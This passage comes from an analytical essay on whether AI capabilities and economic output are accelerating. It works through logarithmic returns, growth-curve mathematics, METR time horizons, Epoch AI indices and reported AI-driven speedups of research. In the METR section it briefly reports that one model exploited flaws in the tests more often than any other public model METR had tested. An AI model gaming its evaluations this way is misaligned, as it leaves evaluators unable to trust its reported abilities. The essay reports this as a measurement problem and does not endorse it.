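where a, b and g are constants.

In the equation for output, output multiplies without limit over time. The equation for the score has no time variable, so it gives a forecast only with an added assumption about how fast the input grows. Both equations can hold at once. If output grows by 2% a year and a fixed share of it pays for research, research spending also grows by 2% a year, and a score with logarithmic returns to that spending rises by the same number of points each year.

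Straight lines on logarithmic plots can therefore mean very different things.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Meaning of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of output | Time | Exponential growth |
| Score | Logarithm of inputs | Logarithmic returns |
| Logarithm of score | Logarithm of inputs | Returns that follow a power law |
| Logarithm of output | Logarithm of time since a starting date | Output rises as a power of time, and its growth rate keeps falling |
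| Logarithm of output | Logarithm of time left before an end date | Hyperbolic growth, with a singularity on that date |

Roodman's plot of world output is the last kind, with 2047 as its end date. On the same axes, a curve of steady exponential growth would flatten as 2047 approached.

### Steady growth of about 2% a year

The best evidence for exponential growth comes from the United States, where income per person has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870. The rate was roughly 1.8% up to 1929 and 2.2% from then until 2007. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this time, but none changed the growth rate much for long. Income per person fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression but was back on its earlier trend by the early 1940s.

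Charles Jones tested the trend in 1995 by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987. The forecast was off by only about 5%. A hyperbola with B = 0.55, starting from growth of 1.8% in 1929, would have put 1987 income about two-thirds higher than a straight line would.

The line is straight partly because it begins in 1870. Between 1820 and 1870, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison, American income per person grew by only about 1.3% a year, and in earlier centuries growth was slower still almost everywhere. The line is also straight only because it shows income per person. Total output bends downward on a logarithmic scale, because American population growth has fallen from about 1.9% a year between 1870 and 1929 to less than 1% now.

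The American record of income per person counts against the idea that technology speeds up growth automatically. The United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of this period, yet a century of new inventions did little more than keep its growth rate steady. This record cannot directly refute Roodman's hyperbola, which describes total world output.

### Why the line has been straight

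The record of steady growth fits Jones's semi-endogenous model, in which a constant growth rate requires ever more researchers. In a 2022 review of growth research, Jones estimated the sources of American growth, which has been about 2% a year since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot continue unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
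| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only so many years in school |
| Fewer barriers to jobs that suit people's talents | 0.3 | Once the barriers are gone, the gain is complete |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| More people, and so more researchers | 0.3 | Population growth is slowing |

If only population growth remained, income per person would eventually grow by about 0.3% a year. The exact split depends on Jones's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but on any estimate most of these sources must run out. Some could last a long time. If 1% of workers did research and that share rose by 3% a year, it would take 77 years to reach 10%.

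On this account, the line is straight because several temporary causes happened to add up to nearly the same growth rate for a century and a half, not because growth follows a law. Anyone who extends the line by another century needs a reason to expect new causes to replace the old ones at the same pace.

This objection can support a forecast of slower growth, or of faster growth if AI systems take over research. Open Philanthropy concludes that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out faster growth in the future, but also finds stagnation highly plausible.

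### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science has logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that Rescher worked backwards from two observations. First-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady pace, while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. If the number of discoveries is F = c·t and resources are R = e^(ht), then t = log(R)/h, and so

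F = (c/h)·log R.

The algebra is right, but the evidence is weak because time and resources rose together. Discoveries might have come at the same pace with much less money if each had to wait for the one before it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing fields whose budgets grew at different rates.

Cotton-Barratt derived the same law from theory before he knew of Rescher's work. He assumed that a field contains many separate problems whose costs vary enormously and whose benefits vary much less. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. Researchers who start with the cheapest solve the first ten for $10 million, the first twenty for $110 million and all thirty for $1.11 billion. Each further group of ten raises total spending about tenfold. If every problem cost about the same, the number solved would instead rise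 in proportion to spending.

New drugs seem to fit the law. American regulators have approved them at a roughly constant rate while research budgets have risen exponentially. Thorstad cites more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

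He also expects the law to fail early in a field, when returns may be higher, and late, when they may be lower. Similarly, Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. Under a square-root law, exponentially growing inputs still give exponentially growing results, at half the growth rate. Logarithmic returns in mature sciences are therefore limited evidence about a field as young as AI research.

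Rescher's law is also limited to first-rate findings. According to Sandberg, second-rate findings may grow in proportion to investment and can still be useful. They may matter a great deal in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

Rescher also applied the idea to knowledge itself, arguing that it grows only linearly when information grows exponentially (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nicholas Rescher*). A review of his later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that each additional feature used to describe things multiplies the information but only adds to knowledge. For example, ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different descriptions, and eleven allow 2,048. This version is closer to a definition than a discovery, because if knowledge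 means the logarithm of information, it must grow linearly when information grows exponentially, however useful the new information is.

### Five tasks that need ever more computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) provide more direct evidence in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a logarithmic curve and a power law to each.

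| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by logarithmic fit | Power-law exponent | Variation explained by power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% | 0.05 | 80% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% | 0.05 | 63% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | Error lower by 0.33°F | 94% | 0.04 | 92% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 0.04 | 88% |
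| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 0.11 | 78% |

Computing power in these fields grew by 38% to 145% a year, while performance improved by a roughly constant amount each year. For example, the average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while computing power at the weather agency NOAA grew by about 50% a year.

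Chess shows why such returns can occur. If each player always has ten choices, a program needs ten times as much calculation to look one move further ahead, so the depth of its search rises with the logarithm of computing power. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated a gain of 200 rating points for every tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found.

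The other estimates are less secure. Computing power grew almost exponentially in most of these fields, so its logarithm rose almost linearly with time. Anything else that improved steadily, such as better programs, could therefore look like an effect of faster computers. Thompson and colleagues mention a test suggesting that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov, so better software evidently accounts for much of the progress in chess. They acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing power.

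The effects are hard to separate in the oil data. BP's computing power grew by 70% a year, which at 43 points per tenfold increase should have raised its success rate by about 10 points a year. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling became harder as the easier wells ran out, lowering the success rate by 14 points a year. Together, these estimates would imply that the success rate fell by more than 80 points in two decades, which is hardly believable.

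Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on engineering experiments to show that computing causes the improvement. NOAA, for example, can test the value of a computer twice as fast by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Such tests are evidence that computing helps, but they are weaker evidence for the shape of the curve over a millionfold range.

The data do not clearly favour a logarithm over a power law. For a chess program that examines 100 million positions a second, the logarithmic fit gives a rating of about 3,010 and the power law about 2,950. The two fits diverge widely only far outside the data. At 100 million times that speed, the logarithmic fit gives about 4,950 and the power law about 7,400. The 2022 abstract contrasts its logarithmic result with the power laws that economists usually assume. The abstract of *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023)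 instead calls the same result "in line with economic theory".

The logarithmic curves can't continue forever either. Nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the error in three-day forecasts to zero, below which it can't fall.

### Thorstad's use of the evidence

Thorstad uses these five cases against the idea that machine intelligence will grow hyper-exponentially. He has in mind forecasts such as one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in whose model intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. His argument runs roughly as follows:

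1. On tasks that seem to require intelligence, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains.
2. Performance on such tasks is a reasonable guide to intelligence.
3. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore require hyper-exponential growth in computing, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even more.

He also argues from transistor counts, which rose from 3,500 in the best circuits of 1972 to 114 billion in those of 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

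The conclusion follows if ability is exactly the logarithm of computing power. Computing is then the exponential of ability, so ability can grow exponentially only if computing grows double exponentially. However, Thorstad applies the argument to any case in which intelligence grows "sublinearly", or less than in proportion to computing, and this broader version fails. Suppose ability rises with the square root of computing, so that four times the computing doubles it. If computing then grows by 50% a year, ability grows by about 22% a year, which is still exponential.

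The same problem affects his use of scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's prediction errors shrink as its developers use more computing, data or parameters. He points out that these laws are power laws and so give less than proportional returns. But under a power law, exponential growth in computing reduces the error by a constant percentage each year. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing reduces the error by 11%.

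Premise 2 is also open to doubt. The five tasks are narrow, and three of their measures have a natural limit. Forecast error cannot fall below zero, a protein score cannot exceed 100, and the success rate of oil drilling cannot exceed 100%. Thorstad replies that defenders of the singularity are welcome to propose a better measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate now available is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, though researchers disagree about how well it represents general ability.

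He also considers the reply that performance rose slowly only because each improvement was harder than the last. He says this doesn't solve the problem, since later improvements would be harder too. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects growth to speed up merely because computers keep getting faster, but it is less convincing against forecasts like Solomonoff's, in which better machines make computing power itself grow faster.

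### How logarithmic returns behave in a feedback loop

Suppose ability S is the natural logarithm of resources R, such as computing power. Then

S′ = R′/R,

so the yearly gain in ability equals the growth rate of resources. Whether ability accelerates depends on what happens to that growth rate.

If resources grow exponentially for reasons unrelated to AI, then R′ = gR and S′ = g, so ability rises linearly. Thompson and colleagues describe this pattern, in which better performance does not make computing grow faster.

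If ability adds to resources directly, so that R′ = log R, the growth rate of resources is log(R)/R. R grows much faster than log R, so the growth rate falls towards zero. Resources eventually rise roughly as t·log(t), which is only a little faster than linearly, and ability rises more and more slowly.

If ability instead raises the percentage growth rate of resources, then R′ = R·log R, and resources grow double exponentially, as in Kurzweil's n·log(n) model. Ability grows exponentially, because S′ = S. This loop produces the computing power that Thorstad considers unreasonably demanding.

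In every case in the table, ability starts at 1 and resources initially grow at 10% a year. The table gives resources as multiples of their starting level.

| Year | R′ ∝ R: resources | Ability | R′ ∝ log R: resources | Ability | R′ ∝ R·log R: resources | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 3 | 4.7 | 2.6 | about 600 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 20 | 4 | 7.5 | 3.0 | about 190 million | 20 |
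| 50 | 148 | 6 | 14 | 3.7 | 10^64 | 148 |

All three have the same logarithmic returns, so we cannot tell from those returns alone whether growth will accelerate. Bostrom's own formula helps explain the difference. It sets the speed of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. With logarithmic returns, recalcitrance is proportional to R, because each additional unit takes a fixed multiple of everything spent so far. If design effort depends only on the best machine's ability, S′ = S/R, and growth slows. If doubling the computing also lets twice as many copies of that machine work, design effort is S·R, the two Rs cancel, and S′ = S.

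The number of copies could grow very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if recent trends in chips, investment and algorithms lasted another decade, developers could do ten billion times as much work with AI as they can now. A logarithmic score for the best system does not measure this increase in quantity.

However, copies may duplicate one another's work. If this reduces the effect of their number to R^0.6, the loop becomes R′ = R^0.6·log R. From the starting point in the table, the growth rate rises by a little over a third and then falls towards zero. With any exponent on R below 1, the growth rate eventually falls towards zero. Logarithmic returns therefore rule out lasting acceleration if extra copies also have diminishing returns and nothing else strengthens the loop.

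A stronger feedback loop would cause a singularity even with logarithmic returns. Suppose greater ability improves both the design of chips and the factories that make them, and the two effects multiply. Then R′ = R·(log R)² and S′ = S², so S becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody has shown that real chip production works this way, but the example requires only one more feedback channel.

These cases also bear on Thorstad's dispute with the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. The R·log R loop produces proportional growth because each year's gain in ability is a fixed share of existing ability. To support his view, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing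 cannot show that such returns would last through many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. The R·log R loop fits Chalmers's claim but does not resolve either objection.

Logarithmic returns are a stronger argument against enormous gains than against acceleration. Suppose resources can grow only 20 trillion-fold, the ratio of the Sun's power output to the power people now use. In the R·log R case, resources would reach that limit after about 35 years, when ability would be around 32 times its starting level. Doubling the limit would raise that multiple by only 0.7. Machines thousands of times as intelligent as people, which some forecasts predict, would then be out of reach, provided the ability score is a sensible measure of intelligence.

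### The choice of unit

The Elo scale, the usual system for rating chess players, is already logarithmic. A player with a lead of 400 points should score ten times as much as the opponent, and one with a lead of 242 points about four times as much. Ten times the computing adds about 242 points, so it multiplies the ratio of a program's expected score to a given opponent's by about four. Measured by that ratio, the returns to computing follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6. Chess programs gained an average of 38 points a year, which is exponential growth of about 24% a year in the same ratio.

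Weather forecasting has the same ambiguity. A European forecasting centre divided the atmosphere into blocks 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. The model's detail improved exponentially, by about 9% a year, but errors in temperature forecasts fell roughly linearly over a similar period.

Both units are valid, but Thorstad's argument needs one that measures intelligence. He asks defenders of the singularity to explain what it could mean for a computer to be 33 million times more intelligent. The same question applies to his conclusion that intelligence has grown less than in proportion to hardware, because that comparison is meaningless on a scale without a natural zero and equal units. The useful measure for a feedback loop is how much a better machine speeds up research, and for a forecast of output it is how much people would pay for the machine's work.

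An AI system's test score can rise linearly while its economic value rises exponentially. Suppose the score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective computing, which combines hardware power with algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows about tenfold a year, so the score would rise by about 10 points a year. If every 10 points added $1 billion to the value of the system's work, value would also grow linearly. But if every 10 points halved the system's error rate, it could work twice as long, on average, before making a mistake, and customers might pay twice as much for it. Value would then double every year. The score alone cannot show which will happen. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in computing may bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between.

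The mathematics is short. If S = b·log C, where C is computing power, and value is V = e^(kS), then

V = C^(kb).

When the score rises with the logarithm of computing, value rises as a power of computing. If developers spend all that value on more computing at a fixed price, C′ is proportional to C^(kb), and a singularity follows whenever k·b is above 1. The score would still rise only logarithmically with computing whether k·b were 0.5 or 1.5.

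Changing the unit can also make growth look slower. Cotton-Barratt notes that people's quality of life seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of their consumption. If so, steady consumption growth of 2% a year improves life by the same amount each year. Explosive growth of 30% a year would improve it about thirteen times as fast, but still linearly.

Cotton-Barratt applies the same reasoning to research. Regulators count new drugs one by one, so logarithmic returns appear as a disappointing, constant number of approvals. Improvements in manufacturing, by contrast, often multiply one another, as Moravec assumed for computers. If the number of such improvements rises with the logarithm of production, and production grows exponentially, costs fall exponentially. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests that slow progress in drugs and rapid progress in chips could have the same cause.

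When discoveries multiply in this way, Rescher's law is compatible with Jones's equation for research. Suppose each tenfold increase in total research effort brings three discoveries, and each discovery doubles the efficiency of AI software. Efficiency then rises eightfold with each tenfold increase, so the returns to research, r, are about 0.9. With four discoveries, efficiency rises sixteenfold and r is about 1.2. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and no work were duplicated, growth would slow with three discoveries per tenfold increase and lead to a singularity with four.

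## Which curve the measurements fit

In a mathematical model, a small change in an exponent or a unit can turn steady growth into a singularity. Measurements can narrow the choice of curves, but only if a series is long and precise enough to show how its growth rate changes. On most of the available measures, AI progress sped up around 2024. It is much harder to tell whether it has kept speeding up since, and economic output has not visibly accelerated.

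### How to tell the curves apart

The simplest test is to plot the logarithm of a quantity against time and look for an upward bend. Comparing the quantity's growth rate with its level can then show which curve fits. On an exponential path, the growth rate does not depend on the level. On a double exponential path, each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount to its growth rate. On a hyperbolic path, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so regressing the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithm of the level estimates B.

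Measurement errors distort this regression. If one value is too high, growth seems too fast just before it and too slow just after. The error then creates a false correlation between level and growth, which is positive if the analyst pairs the value with the growth before it and negative if the analyst uses the growth after it.

Even perfect data can be misleading if a new source of growth is replacing an old one. Suppose an old technology produces 99 units and grows by 10% a year, while a new one produces 1 unit and doubles every year.

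| Year | Old | New | Total | Growth of total in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 4 | 145 | 16 | 161 | 15% |
| 6 | 175 | 64 | 239 | 25% |
| 8 | 212 | 256 | 468 | 46% |
| 10 | 257 | 1,024 | 1,281 | 72% |
| 12 | 311 | 4,096 | 4,407 | 89% |
| 14 | 376 | 16,384 | 16,760 | 96% |

Between years 4 and 8 the total and its growth rate both roughly triple, as they would on a hyperbola with B = 1. A forecaster who fitted that curve in year 8 would predict an infinite total a little over two years later. But the growth rate levels off just below 100%, because both technologies had been growing exponentially all along. Distinguishing the two patterns requires data from after the switch.

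Fitting each curve to the early part of a series and checking how well it predicts the rest is a better test than closeness of fit.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software and research. METR (2026) explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how much human labour the tasks would take, not how long a model can work alone, and that people often overstate how precise the estimates are.

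In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of the leading models, with doubling times calculated from METR's central estimates and the models' release dates.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | Range | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | – |
| GPT-4, updated | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | almost no change |
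| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 117 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 50 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 188 days |

METR's fitted trend has a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold per year. Either hyper-exponential growth or a single switch from a slow trend to a fast one would produce this pattern. The last column of the table fits a switch slightly better, because each doubling on a hyperbola should take less time than the one before, but the doublings after o3 took longer.

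The estimates are too rough to show which curve fits. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimates imply a doubling every 113 days. Using opposite ends of the two models' ranges gives doubling times from 60 to 400 days, although the real uncertainty is smaller because some errors affect both models alike.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Moving from the old set to the new one shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for GPT-5 rose. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the mistake had exaggerated the upward bend. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would be 130 days instead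 of 113.

A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results for models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures. If growth had kept accelerating, the post-2023 figure should have fallen further, but the correction would have hidden some of the fall.

METR is also running out of tasks that the best models cannot do. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. The full title of a November paper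 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The measurements rule out a single steady exponential from 2019 to the present. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, well below the 196 days for the full series. But the data are not enough to tell whether growth switched from one exponential to a faster one, or followed a double exponential or a mild hyperbola.

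### Eight curves in competition

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, makes the most direct comparison of growth curves. It tests eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. It fits each curve to the data up to a certain date, compares the curve's predictions with the next six months of data, then adds another observation and repeats the process.

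A single straight line did poorly on three of the measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an index of mathematical ability. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning models began with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

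Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The eight curves did not include an ordinary hyperbola in the time horizon. Epoch AI worked with the logarithm of the horizon, so its hyperbolic curve implied a much steeper rise than an ordinary hyperbola, and its exponential curve was a double exponential in the horizon itself. A poor fit for the steepest curve would therefore not rule out a milder singularity.

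The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

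### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked for a single break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the break came in April 2024, when progress by the leading models rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% range for the increase was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

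The two-line fit scored better than a single line, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also won in about 80% to 90% of random resamples of the data. But the data included only 17 leading models, and the researchers did not compare the break with a smooth exponential rise in the index.

Data after the break are more informative about hyper-exponential growth. Epoch AI later found that the index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scores can be divided into two periods of about ten months each.

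| Period | First and last leading model | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

If progress had been 50% faster in the second period, Claude Fable 5 would have scored about 169 instead of 162. A straight line fitted to these models predicts a score of 165 for early September 2026, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166 overall. It scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

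The index therefore rules out both a steady rise at the old rate and a strong acceleration among public models during those two years. It does not rule out a slight acceleration, because a 10% rise in yearly progress from one period to the next would have added only about a point to the June score, which is less than the score's uncertainty.

The index is logarithmic, like a chess rating, so a steady gain in points each year means that a model's odds of answering a given question correctly grow exponentially.

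### How much of the trend comes from more computing

Ability could also rise steadily because companies keep buying more computers, without AI speeding up research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance for the same money improves about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms is higher, at about sixfold a year.

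If a tenfold increase in any of these has the same effect on the index, each one's share of the trend is proportional to the logarithm of its growth factor. Hardware and investment together account for 42% to 55% of the total, or about 6 to 8 of the 14 points a year, with investment alone contributing 4 to 5. If spending stopped rising but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the index would rise by roughly 9 or 10 points a year. Algorithmic progress might slow, though, because researchers use much of the extra computing to test new algorithms.

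Rising inputs do not easily explain why progress sped up in 2024, because the computing power used for the largest training runs had already been growing about fourfold a year for a decade. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers relied more heavily on training by reward, and models produced longer chains of reasoning and used more computing to answer each question. Some of these gains may be temporary, since a company can increase the share of its computing devoted to a new kind of training only until it reaches 100%.

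### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The strongest evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of that statement, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's indicators.

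METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining data on unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI sped it up by about a further 60%.

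Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details could help other developers go faster and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

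The estimate also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Part of the acceleration may therefore be Anthropic catching up. On Epoch AI's public figures, Anthropic's best models gained 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and 22 points a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. The leading models across all companies improved steadily by about 15 points a year, while Anthropic went from 3 points behind the leader to first place. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the second period ends in July with Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5.

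Unreleased models strengthen the case for a real acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump with the same pace before and after it, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including the internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. It also reports that METR said its result might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

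Even a reliable measurement of a twofold increase in pace would not show which curve progress follows, because it covers only two periods. Their midpoints are about December 2024 and April 2026, sixteen months apart. The table shows the pace of progress under three curves that all double it between those dates, with the earlier pace set to 1.

| Curve | December 2024 | April 2026 | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 |
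|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch between two exponentials | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Hyperbola | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

The date in the last row depends heavily on the measured acceleration. Across METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3, the hyperbola would reach infinity anywhere from December 2026 to September 2030. The date does not depend on B, because on any hyperbola the growth rate doubles each time the remaining years halve. The public index is already evidence against a hyperbola ending in August 2027, which would have made progress about 50% faster in the second period of Epoch's data than in the first. Another year of measurements at Anthropic should distinguish all three curves, if outsiders are allowed to see the measurements.

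OpenAI publishes more detailed figures but verifies them itself. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These gains don't show the shape of the growth curve, because any growth curve can pass through two points. The mix of tasks may also have changed as employees learned what the agents could do. OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's own trend.

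In the same report, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. A team willing to give up 40% of its people to keep its agents values the agents as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. That benefit is substantial but much smaller than the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

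The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such company data refute the forecasts based on METR's horizons. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He thinks tests favour tidy problems with clear answers, while real work is messier. His data are strong evidence against using test horizons to measure research ability. But four months is too short a period to show whether growth on real tasks is exponential, and slower growth can still accelerate.

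### Output and productivity

World output grew by a little over 3% in both 2023 and 2024, and American output by just under 3%. American output per hour rose by an average of 2% to 3% a year, which is within its normal post-war range. All of these rates are within the range seen over the past few decades.

Measured growth rates are far below the almost 8% that a hyperbola ending in 2047, Roodman's median date, would require for 2024. But they are compatible with a slower hyperbola that starts at 3% in 2019 and becomes infinite around 2080. That curve requires 3.3% growth in 2024, and the rise of 0.3 points is much smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year. If yearly growth varies by about 1.5 points around its trend, the average for a decade is uncertain by about half a point. The slower hyperbola averages roughly 4% in the 2030s, compared with 3% on an exponential path, so economists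 might need data up to about 2040 to tell the two curves apart.

Rapid growth in the AI industry alone cannot settle the question sooner. If AI investment took up 1% of output and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would equal all of today's output in about five years, so its growth must slow long before then, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. Spending by individual users can rise even faster for a short time. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents, valued at the company's public prices, rose from about $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October. At that rate, it would grow more than 250-fold in a year.

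Such a boom can also make total output look hyper-exponential for a few years, as in the example of the two technologies. If AI investment started at 1% of output and everything else grew by 3% a year, total growth would be 4.5% in the first year, 6.5% in the second, 11% in the third and 22% in the fourth. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because workers and materials that go into data centres can't be used elsewhere. It also counts only what companies spend on AI, which could rise steeply even if the machines added little to what customers can buy.

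*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares studies whose predictions of AI's economic effects range from a gain of a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. A gain of 3% over ten years adds only 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, too little to detect in the output figures. Forecasts of explosive growth would be easy to test once the predicted boom was due. Until then, normal growth in output is evidence against an explosion that has already begun, but only weak evidence about one that depends on machines nobody has built yet.
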